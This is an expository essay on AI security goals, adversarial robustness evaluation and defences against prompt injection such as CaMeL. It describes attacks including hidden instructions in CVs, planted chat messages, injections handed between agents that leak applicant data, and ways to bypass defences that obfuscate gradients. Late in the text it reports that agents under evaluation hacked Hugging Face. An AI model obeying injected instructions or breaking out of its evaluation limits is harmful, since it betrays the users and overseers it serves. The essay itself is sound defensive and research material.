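A security goal is a property that an attacker wants to break. A thief wants patient records, a saboteur wants a car to misread a stop sign, and an extortionist wants a service to stay down until somebody pays. Nobody attacks a system to make it less documented. A burglar may cut a security camera's cable, but only to steal the jewellery, and losing the camera alone does the householder little harm. By this reasoning, interpretability and documentation are controls, meaning measures that protect a goal, like cameras, locks and alarms, and calling them components of security confuses ends with means.

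The distinction between goals and controls matters in practice because an owner can replace a control with a better one. If mathematicians could prove that a recogniser reads every altered stop sign correctly, its owner could stop trying to understand the parameters without making the system less secure. If interpretability were a goal in itself, the owner would still have to provide it. Treating controls as goals also rewards developers for effort rather than results. A developer with a long technical file and many saliency maps could claim that a system was partly secure even if the network contained a backdoor.

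The three goals cover most cases in which attackers tamper with explanations or records. A training log is data and an explanation is an output, so forging either one violates its integrity. A developer who wants an auditor to approve a biased model is harder to classify. LIME, a popular explanation method, queries a model on many altered copies of an input. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) cites earlier work showing that a dishonest developer can detect such queries and make the model look fair in an audit. This developer owns the system and has not broken into anything. One can still call the false explanation a loss of integrity, but the developer's real target is the auditor's ability to understand the model.

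Robustness against attackers differs because attackers do want to defeat it. Vassilev and colleagues use "robustness" for the ability of machine-learning algorithms to withstand attacks, and they list secure, robust and resilient operation together as things AI systems need. Those who keep three goals can therefore count this kind of robustness as part of integrity. They disagree with the BSI authors mainly about interpretability and documentation.

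### How NIST sorts attacks

The NIST taxonomy uses the three-goal view. For predictive AI, which includes sign recognisers, Vassilev and colleagues classify an attacker's objectives as availability breakdown, integrity violation or privacy compromise. They define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system fall short of its intended objectives and produce the predictions the attacker wants. Their index has no heading for attacks on interpretability or documentation.

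NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, lists "secure and resilient" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. An organisation that follows the framework would still examine everything proposed for assessment in the BSI paper, but it would not call all of it security.

For generative AI, such as chatbots, the taxonomy adds a fourth kind of violation, misuse. It also has a heading for supply-chain attacks, which are a way into the system rather than something the attacker wants to break. NIST's index therefore does not exactly follow the principle behind it.

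### Misuse and misaligned outputs

Misuse fits none of the three goals well. Suppose someone persuades a chatbot to ignore its restrictions and give instructions for making a weapon. The chatbot's files are intact, the service is running, and no private data have leaked. The victim may never have used the system. Vassilev and colleagues explain that protections against harmful uses became a target for attack as developers built them into their models.

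One way to keep three goals is to widen the definition of integrity. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) places jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, under integrity because the output departs from the model's safety guidelines. The drawback is that integrity then covers any output the provider would rather not see.

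Another way is to treat misuse as a failure of authorisation. A mail server that lets strangers send spam is also intact and running, but administrators regard it as insecure because people are using it without permission. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot's users do have permission to ask questions, and whether a particular question is allowed depends on its meaning, which is much harder to check than a password.

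The NIST report instead adds a fourth category, misuse. Attackers do set out to misuse models, so preventing misuse passes the test for a security goal. Interpretability still fails that test, so someone who holds the three-goal view can accept this fourth goal without treating explanations or documentation as security goals.

The two groups also disagree about more familiar attacks on language models:

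| Attack | Vassilev and colleagues | Villa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse | Confidentiality |
| Data poisoning | Availability, integrity | Availability, integrity |
| Backdoor | Integrity, privacy | Integrity |
| Membership inference | Privacy | Confidentiality |

Classifying attacks by what the attacker wants works well for purposes but poorly for techniques. Prompt injection is the hardest case because it is a technique that an attacker can use for almost any purpose. An injected instruction might make an assistant forward private e-mails, give false answers or stop working.

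The other hard case is "misaligned outputs", which NIST lists under integrity for generative AI. A model can produce these even when its parameters still match their original hash. The U.S. Code's definition of integrity concerns improper modification or destruction of information, so it is hard to say what has lost its integrity here. NIST's definition for predictive AI fits this case better because it requires interference and misperformance but no altered data.

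But that definition requires an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures outside adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy, and Villa and colleagues count a failure without an attacker as a safety problem. The same bad answer can therefore be a security violation or a safety problem, depending on its cause. An operator who sees only the answer often can't tell whether it comes from a planted backdoor or from poor training. Classifying the failure requires examining the model or finding out how its developers made it, so applying a definition that leaves out interpretability and documentation may still require both.

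### Security as a game

Cryptographers define security with games. They specify what an attacker may see and do, state what counts as winning, and call a system secure if no efficient attacker wins noticeably more often than a baseline. Villa and colleagues apply this method to AI and aim to cover confidentiality, integrity and availability in a single game. Simplified, it runs as follows:

1. The system gathers training data and learns from them in one or more rounds. If the threat model allows it, the attacker can replace the data in a round.
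2. The attacker receives whatever access the threat model grants, such as the finished parameters or the right to send queries.
3. The attacker chooses a prompt and, if allowed, the context, which is the other material the model reads, such as a web page.
4. The model produces a result. The attacker wins if φ(prompt, context, result) is false.

The predicate φ is a test that returns true when the result is correct, useful and harmless, and false otherwise. A second predicate, ψ, rules out trivial wins, such as when an attacker who controls all the training data teaches a model that elephants can fly and then asks it whether they can.

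Models make mistakes without any help, so the attacker gets credit only for the extra ones. If a system gives acceptable results with probability at least p when nobody is attacking it, the attacker's advantage is

Adv = Pr(attacker wins) − (1 − p)

Suppose p is 0.95. An attacker who can force a bad result 30% of the time has an advantage of 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. The system is secure at level ε if no efficient attacker has an advantage greater than ε.

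At first sight, the game supports the three-goal view. Security in the game does not depend on whether anyone understands the model or has documented it, so an uninterpretable, undocumented network could be perfectly secure. Seeing the model's parameters appears in the game only as something that can help the attacker.

But the game combines all three goals in φ, and some attacks do not fit. An attacker who extracts a model collects thousands of answers, each of them acceptable, while the game evaluates only the last one. Energy-latency attacks also fit poorly, because φ takes a prompt, a context and a result but no measure of time. A correct answer that arrives too late counts as a success unless the result includes the delay. Villa and colleagues also say that their games do not model gray-box attackers.

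The greatest difficulty is φ, which the paper describes as "not implementable". In a typical encryption game, a program can check whether the attacker guessed correctly which of two messages was encrypted. No program can check in general whether an answer is correct, useful and harmless, so estimating an attacker's advantage requires people or another model to stand in for φ. A proof would avoid the need for a stand-in, but Vassilev and colleagues note that the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no information-theoretic security proofs. The game therefore defines security without providing a way to establish that a given network meets the definition.

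For membership inference, Villa and colleagues use an existing game. The attacker chooses every training record but one, and two candidates for the last place. A coin toss decides which candidate is included, and the attacker examines the trained model and guesses which it was. They argue that a classifier secure in this game could not tell a cat from a dog, because a model cannot both learn from a record and hide it. This seems too strong for ordinary training sets. Thousands of cat photographs contain much the same information, so a model can learn what a cat looks like while hiding its dependence on any one of them, though in practice this protection reduces accuracy somewhat.

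Their most useful result for the three-goal view concerns splitting φ into parts, such as helpfulness and harmlessness:

φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂

A "creative" model proposes answers that satisfy φ₂, and a "boring" model accepts or rejects them according to φ₁. Villa and colleagues prove that if each model is reliable and secure for its own requirement, the combination is reliable and secure for both. A designer can then add a requirement without redefining the others. But when the boring model rejects an answer, the user gets no answer, which is safe but seldom helpful.

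### When one property costs another

A second argument for keeping three goals is that the other properties can conflict with security. Vassilev and colleagues hold that a developer cannot maximise all the attributes of trustworthy AI at once, because past a certain point improving one makes another worse. If robustness and interpretability were components of security, and improving either one made the training data easier to steal, that improvement would make the system both more and less secure.

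The best-known evidence concerns adversarial training, a common way to make a network robust. At each step, the developer's software alters the training images to fool the network and then trains the network on the altered images. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences on three sets of images. An attacker had to say whether an image came from the training set, and half the images did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives their results for ordinary training and three of the defences on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. "Attacked" means the experimenters altered each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

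| Training method | Accuracy, new images | Accuracy, new images attacked | Accuracy, training images attacked | Attacker's best accuracy on membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0% | 0% | 57.43% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.25% | 46.61% | 96.08% | 75.67% |
| Distributional variant | 90.10% | 25.92% | 40.56% | 67.16% |
| Difference-based variant | 87.99% | 46.50% | 76.06% | 67.08% |

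The leak arises because adversarial training makes the network stable around its training images, and much of this stability does not carry over to new ones. A network trained with the standard method withstood attacks on 96% of training images but only 47% of new images. An attacker can therefore alter an image slightly and check the network's confidence. If the confidence stays high, the image was probably in the training set. Song and colleagues measure the attacker's advantage as twice the amount by which the attacker's accuracy exceeds 50%. Adversarial training raised this advantage from 14.86% to 51.34%. On a set of face images, one defence multiplied the advantage by up to 4.5. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers gave the attacker the best possible confidence threshold.

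The table also shows that all three defences made the network less accurate on ordinary images. The loss of confidentiality varied between defences. The standard and difference-based methods were almost equally robust on new images, but the attacker's accuracy was nearly nine percentage points lower against the difference-based method. A developer who measured only robustness would have no reason to prefer that method.

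Explanations can also reveal whether a record was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues studied gradient explanations, which report how much a small change in each input feature would change the output. A network's predictions are usually more confident on records it was trained on, so small changes to those records affect the output less and the numbers in the explanation vary less. Their attacker classified a record as training data if this variation fell below a threshold.

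The attack worked on shoppers' records with 600 features and records of Texas hospital stays with 6,170. It failed on two datasets with far fewer features and on photographs, where the variation differed greatly from one image to the next. When the attacker already knew the model's loss on a record, the researchers found no evidence that the explanation revealed anything more. The result shows that explanations can leak information, but not that they do so in general.

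With two other methods, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input), the attacker did no better than chance. Shokri and colleagues suspect that this privacy comes with lower-quality explanations. Both methods query the model on unnatural inputs, so they may not detect that it has memorised its training records. Explanations that show people the training records with the most influence on a decision reveal far more. An attacker who collected enough of these could reconstruct almost an entire dataset when the data had many features, and records from minorities were especially exposed.

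An explanation can also give away the model. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, begin with a linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a weight:

f(x) = w · x, so ∇f(x) = w

The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so a single explanation reveals the whole model. Copying a neural network takes more queries. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the researchers needed 10 gradient queries to train a copy with 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only predictions. For two larger image networks, gradients cut the number of queries only tenfold. SmoothGrad had stopped the membership attack but made practically no difference to model copying, so an explanation method can protect the training data and still expose the model.

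*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found no type of explanation that was always unsafe. Counterfactual explanations, for example, show what would have changed a decision, such as a higher income on a loan application. In one study, they let an attacker build a copy that agreed with the original model about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. In another, an attacker using them identified 5.13% of the training records in a credit dataset while wrongly flagging 1% of the records that weren't used in training, but did little better than chance in several other settings.

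Oksuz and colleagues also warn against attributing everything an attack achieves to the explanation. The attack should be compared with one by the same attacker without the explanation. One strong membership attack used explanations to decide which parts of an image to alter, but a version without explanations also did much better than older attacks. But explanations can expose people whose data the developer never used for training. Researchers reconstructed customers' private inputs from explanation reports produced with commercial services, so protecting the training data would not have helped. Some defences seem to reduce leakage with little loss of usefulness. In *DeepLeak* (2026), clipping, masking and adding noise to explanations reduced membership leakage by 46.5 to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%.

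The evidence for a conflict between robustness and confidentiality is stronger. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, studied attacks that reconstruct training images. Simple changes to adapt the attacks to each defence raised the leakage on a set of faces by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, with the largest increases for the defences with the strongest reported privacy. More robust models leaked more, across recent defences and ordinary training methods. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) also supports this trade-off, attributing privacy to a model's reliance on features that small changes can disrupt. However, it cites earlier studies that reached different conclusions about whether privacy-preserving training makes models easier to fool, so the trade-off may be avoidable.

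Robustness and interpretability, by contrast, often go together. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the gradients of an ordinary image network look like noise to a person, while those of an adversarially trained one tend to follow the outlines of the object. This is probably because adversarial training makes the network rely less on patterns too faint for people to see. Two of the properties the BSI authors want to add can therefore support each other, even if both make confidentiality harder to keep.

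A property can conflict with the classic security goals and still be a security goal, because the classic goals also conflict with each other. For example, destroying every copy of a file keeps its contents confidential but makes them permanently unavailable. The experiments do support measuring each property separately, since a single security score would hide the loss of confidentiality in Song and colleagues' table.

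Much of the conflict over explanations also depends on who receives them. An auditor can examine a network on the developer's premises without the developer offering explanations to every customer. This prevents explanations from leaking information through public queries, though the auditor's reports also need protection. Restricting explanations to auditors doesn't help if an interpretable model itself leaks more information. The 2025 review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes one study in which membership inference succeeded more often against decision trees and other interpretable models than against opaque ones.

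### A goal that nobody can check

Someone on the BSI side can grant that attackers do not care about interpretability and still object that if nobody can check a goal without a certain property, the goal depends on that property in practice. A matching hash does not show that a network has integrity, because the network may have had a backdoor from the start. The game that Villa and colleagues define cannot show it either, because nobody can compute φ. A buyer who is told that a network has integrity can reasonably ask how the seller knows, and the seller has to base the answer on tests, inspection or the network's history.

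Supporters of the three goals can answer that this confuses a fact with the evidence for it, since a patient can have a fever even if nobody has a thermometer. That is correct, but it is of little help to a certifier, who can certify only what someone has established.

The BSI reply is also limited, because it makes a property necessary only if the property makes checking possible and nothing else does. A buyer with a complete and trustworthy record of a network's training may not need to look inside the network, and a mathematical proof could make both the record and the inspection unnecessary for the inputs it covers. If inspection regularly misses backdoors, a network's integrity cannot usefully depend on it. The strength of the BSI case therefore depends partly on how well the checking tools work in practice against someone trying to defeat them.

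## The case for building security around the model instead of into it

Some security engineers would rather not depend on such checking tools. They assume that an attacker will sooner or later get the model to produce a wrong output, and they design the surrounding system so that this output can do little harm. Banks similarly require a second signature on large payments because a fraudster may deceive one clerk. These engineers welcome a robust or interpretable model, but they think a system's security should not depend on having one.

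### Data and instructions in one stream

Language models are the best argument for this view, because their weakness to prompt injection lies in how they work and better training may never remove it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made this case in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, which has been around for nearly 30 years, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for, say, a name, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never treats data as a command.

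David C argues that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, because a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, regardless of who wrote the preceding ones. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to prioritise its operator's instructions, but these measures only reduce the chance of a successful attack. In his example, an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruitment system's model to approve the candidate. When the system scores the CV, the model may follow that instruction.

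David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that an attacker without privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use. If the owner cannot tolerate the risk that remains after all precautions, a language model may be the wrong choice. David C passes on a rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For example, a model that reads e-mail from strangers should not be able to do anything its owner wouldn't let a stranger do.

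*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) contains a stricter version for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper accepts that such agents will be less versatile, because its authors think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to be reliably safe.

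BSI took a similar position in November 2025 in a guide to evasion attacks on language models, among which it counts prompt injections and jailbreaks. It warned that there is "no single bullet proof solution", The Decoder reported in *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. The guide includes measures inside the model, such as adversarial training, but according to Hussain, in *BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, its suggested baseline starts with limiting the actions a model can trigger to those the task requires. BSI also recommends asking users to confirm explicitly before the system executes an action, according to Paganini (2025) in *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*.

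BSI still calls for transparency. Its baseline also includes labelling model-generated data and making the basis for decisions traceable. BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, published *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), which recommends transparent decision-making alongside limited access rights and human supervision of critical decisions. Human supervision depends on transparency because a person who has to approve an action needs some idea of why the model proposes it.

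### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

One of the best-known designs of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out their work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with the small task of finding Bob's e-mail address in a chat channel and sending him the time of a meeting.

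1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program with three steps: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
2. The interpreter runs the first step and stores the chat messages in a variable. The privileged model never sees them.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an e-mail address.
4. The interpreter attaches a tag to the address, recording where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from the address inherits this information.
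5. Before sending the message, the interpreter passes the planned action, its contents and their tags to a policy, a short piece of code that allows or refuses the action.

Suppose an attacker has posted a message in the channel telling the assistant to forward everyone's files. The message may deceive the quarantined model, but that model can only return a value, and the program contains no step for forwarding files. The protection comes from the interpreter and the policies, so it works even if neither model recognises the attack. Unlike a network's parameters, the interpreter and policies are code that a person can read and check.

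A subtler attacker might post a false address for Bob. The program then runs as planned and sends the message to the attacker. A policy that blocks any recipient taken from untrusted text would prevent this, but it would also block the user's request, because the user wanted the assistant to get the address from the channel. Someone has to decide in advance which data flows are acceptable, or the user has to approve each one.

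CaMeL's policies also apply to only one action at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. CaMeL cannot naturally express this rule because it covers the whole run. Their extension of CaMeL translates the program into a mathematical model of its possible paths and checks such rules before anything runs. If a check fails, the privileged model receives the path that broke the rule and tries to repair the plan.

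### What the protection achieves and costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates parts of a task to others. The researchers ran 949 combinations of task and planted instruction for each language model and each level of protection. They set no data-flow policies, so the attack success rates in the table reflect only the effect of separating planning from reading.

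| Language model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that got past CaMeL when it was applied to individual agents exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, but an attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents correctly treated the instruction as data, but the coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and e-mailed the applicants' details to the attacker as well. The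 extended version of CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions.

The protection makes agents less useful. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the privileged model has to commit to a plan before any model has read the data. If a file refers to a second file, an ordinary agent can open the second one, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan allowed for it. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that better arrangements of agents can recover only part of the usefulness lost to such controls. CaMeL was also much slower than simple filters in the tests for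 *ToolFence* (2026), partly because its programs are longer than an ordinary agent's responses.

GPT-5.5 resisted every planted instruction without any help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that better models will make CaMeL unnecessary, because stronger attacks tailored to the model might still succeed. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) let a language model rewrite its injections over six rounds, telling it only which ones had worked. One filter that had stopped every fixed injection then let 28% through on one model. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced performance on ordinary tasks the most.

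CaMeL is less effective against false data than against planted instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), separating planning from reading reduced the success rate of false-data attacks only from 49.1% to 25.0%, because the attacker could still trick the quarantined model into extracting the wrong value. Adding ordinary data-flow policies lowered the rate only to 23.1%. It fell to zero when the interpreter also tracked indirect influence. For example, a program might pay £100 or £1,000 depending on a word in an e-mail. Both amounts come from the trusted program, but the e-mail's author determines which one the bank pays. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark.

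Vague requests are a problem for any design that fixes the plan in advance. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on one undefended model succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let outside text determine the action, as in "do everything on my to-do list at this address". When the user named the action, attacks succeeded at most 63.9% of the time. An agent cannot carry out a to-do list without taking instructions from it, so distinguishing data from instructions no longer helps if an attacker can edit the list.

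### Older barriers and the trouble with voting

Engineers were putting barriers around models before language models became common. Berghoff and colleagues complained in 2020 that nearly all research focused on defences inside the AI system, which they regarded as a last line of defence that should be reinforced from outside. Outside measures can work without anyone understanding the network. At a border crossing, for instance, a guard watching several face-recognition gates may notice a disguise that fools the software, and extra sensors can detect a fake face or fingerprint. Background checks on developers make sabotage from within less likely.

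Outside barriers can also redirect attackers to the model. Berghoff and colleagues expect an attacker to choose the easiest route, which at present may bypass the AI. Once the owner blocks the other routes, an attack on the model that used to be too much trouble may become worthwhile.

They also suggest running several models side by side and taking a majority vote. Suppose three models each get 10% of ordinary images wrong when asked whether a sign is a stop sign. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

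3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The vote among the three models has cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. It helps less against attacks because adversarial examples transfer from one model to another. Suppose an attacker has made a sticker that always fools the first model and has a 50% chance of fooling each of the others. The attacker needs to fool only one of the other two, which happens with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The vote therefore prevents only a quarter of the successful attacks, compared with almost three-quarters of the ordinary errors. An attacker who can design the sticker against all three models at once may do better.

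The system could instead raise an alarm whenever the models disagree. The sticker would then go unnoticed only 25% of the time, but the models would also disagree on 27% of ordinary images. An attacker who just wants cars to stop would need to fool only one model, so the alarm protects integrity but reduces availability.

Berghoff and colleagues recommend using models of different types, trained on separately collected data with little overlap. They expect this to reduce an attacker's chances, but call this an intuition. Separate data should also help against poisoning, since an attacker would have to corrupt most of the models' training sets to control the vote.

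### Where limits on actions run out

Limiting actions works best when someone can recognise a harmful action without knowing the right answer to the model's task. For example, sending applicants' details to an unknown address is suspicious whatever the database contains. The recruitment system is harder to protect. With CaMeL, the sentence hidden in the CV could not make the system send e-mails, but the quarantined model might still give the applicant a high score, which the system would then record as the recruiter had asked.

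The barrier around a model can also fail to contain it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

CaMeL addresses a different threat, outsiders who tamper with what a model reads. If the privileged model itself wrote a harmful program, only the policies could stop it.

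A traffic-sign recogniser benefits least from limits on actions, because its output is the decision. The car's program might be "if the sign is a stop sign, brake; otherwise drive on". A sticker on the sign can change which of these two steps the car takes, though it cannot add a new one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and CaMeL's separation of planning from reading permits it. Strict tracking of indirect influence could prevent it, but only by stopping the car from acting on anything it reads from a sign, which would make the recogniser useless.

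Other parts of the car can still help. The sign memory that Wang and colleagues found in a commercial car made it harder to hide signs but easier to plant false ones. A map might show that a limit of 100 makes no sense in a town centre, but it would be less useful at roadworks, where the signs are temporary. Some cars can ask the driver, but Berghoff and colleagues point out that a fully autonomous car by definition cannot rely on one. Braking whenever the system is unsure is dangerous in fast traffic. The car's maker therefore still needs to know how often the network misreads a sign that someone has altered.

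## Can robustness against attackers be measured?

A car maker cannot learn how often a network misreads altered signs from its score on ordinary photographs. The ordinarily trained network in the tests by Song and colleagues, for instance, scored well on new images but got every one of them wrong after an attack. Researchers therefore report a separate figure, robust accuracy. This is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst change the threat model allows:

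robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σ_i min_{x′ ∈ S(x_i)} 1[F(x′) = y_i]

Here x_i is one of n test inputs and y_i is its correct label. S(x_i) is the set of versions of x_i that the attacker may use, including the original. The bracket equals 1 if the network F gives the correct label and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, an input counts as a failure if F mislabels even one version in S(x_i).

Most research on images defines S(x_i) by a distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Colour values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), two images this close look the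 same to a person. A CIFAR-10 photograph has only 3,072 colour values, but 17 options for each value give the attacker roughly 17^3,072 possible versions. Nobody can try them all, so a tester has to search.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

An attack searches for a slightly altered version of an image that the network misclassifies. If it finds one, the network is not robust on that image. If it finds none, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. Suppose an attack leaves 60 of 100 images correctly classified. Robust accuracy on the 100 images is then at most 60%. A better attack might lower this upper bound to 30%, but no attack can raise it.

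A mathematical proof that no allowed version fools the network works from the other side, because an image with a proof certainly counts as robust. The true figure therefore lies between two numbers that people can obtain:

share proved robust ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The gap between the two can be large, and most published figures are of the right-hand kind. This puts the developer of a defence in an awkward position, because a weaker attack makes the defence look better. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs to find only one way through, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

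### How weak tests misled researchers

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted for 2018. The developers of all nine argued that their defences withstood white-box attackers. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, which means that they deprived attackers of a useful gradient for finding adversarial examples but did not remove the examples themselves.

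Some defences did this by cleaning up an image before the network saw it, using a step with no usable gradient. If g is the cleaning step and f is the network, the whole system computes f(g(x)). Athalye and colleagues noticed that g(x) is nearly the same image as x, since a cleaning step that changed much would ruin the picture. Their attack runs the image through g and f as normal, but when it works backwards to calculate which pixels to change, it treats g as if it left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many small steps. For defences that alter each image at random, the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws.

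These methods defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0 and 9% for the six, though four of those figures leave out adversarial training that their developers had proposed adding. Both defences that did not obfuscate gradients used forms of adversarial training. One of them still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at a limit of about 8/255, one of the few results the researchers could not reduce.

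The study also offers some simple checks for an assessor. An attack that takes many steps should succeed more often than one that takes a single step, and an attacker who can see the network's parameters should do better than one who cannot. If the attacker may change the image without limit, the attack should succeed on every image. When a result breaks one of these rules, or when random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed, the test has probably failed to measure how robust the defence is.

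The problem extended beyond one conference. Vassilev and colleagues list two more large evaluations, in which researchers got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and thirteen other defences. Several developers of those thirteen defences had already tried adaptive attacks on their own work. This suggests that someone other than the developer, with no stake in the defence's success, should carry out the attacks.

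### A standard attack and a public ranking

Croce and Hein (2020) tried to take the developer's judgement out of testing. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* introduced their AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Three of the attacks use gradients, while the fourth only queries the model, up to 5,000 times per image, so hiding the gradient does not stop it.

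One of their repairs shows how easily a test can go wrong by accident. A network's last layer produces a score for each class, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the scores are 20 for the correct class, 10 for the runner-up and 0 for a third. The correct class then has a probability of about 0.99995. If the developer multiplies every score by ten, the network makes exactly the same decisions, but the probability is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. The usual loss becomes flat, its gradient becomes zero, and the attack stops moving. Croce and Hein found a published model in which this had happened for almost every pixel value. Their alternative loss divides one difference between scores by another:

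loss = −(z_correct − z_best rival) / (z_highest − z_third highest)

For the original scores this is −(20 − 10)/(20 − 0) = −0.5, and for the multiplied scores it is −(200 − 100)/(200 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores doesn't change the value, so the attack still has a gradient to follow.

"Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks" reports AutoAttack results for more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. The paper presents AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. This modest claim is the right one, because four fixed attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

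The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank more than 120 models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary models that had no robust training. The table shows the most robust model for each kind of test. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes.

| Images | Allowed change | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
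|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Each colour value by up to 8 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 distance up to 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | Each colour value by up to 8 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | Each colour value by up to 4 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The CIFAR-10 figure of 75.28% is a real improvement on the 47% of 2018, though the two figures come from different attacks. It also means an attacker can still make the best model misclassify about a quarter of the images with changes that people would hardly notice. When Bunzel compared the models, the newest one on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so it is hard to judge the recent pace of progress from the leaderboard.

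Bunzel's main concern is the last column. Developers of robust models rarely report what an ordinary model would have scored, so a buyer cannot see how much lower the robust model scores. In the first kind of test, the robust CIFAR-10 models scored on average 7.59 percentage points lower than ordinary models of the same or similar design. On ImageNet the difference was 8.52 points. Some of the CIFAR comparisons are rough because nobody had published a score for exactly the same design, so Bunzel had to use the score of a related design.

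A public ranking with a fixed attack, such as AutoAttack, tempts researchers to build defences that withstand that attack and little else. RobustBench's maintainers therefore restrict the kinds of model they accept, for instance by excluding those with zero gradients, and invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. They argue that adaptive attacks cannot be standardised because the attacker designs each one for a particular defence. Adaptive attacks also take a lot of expert time.

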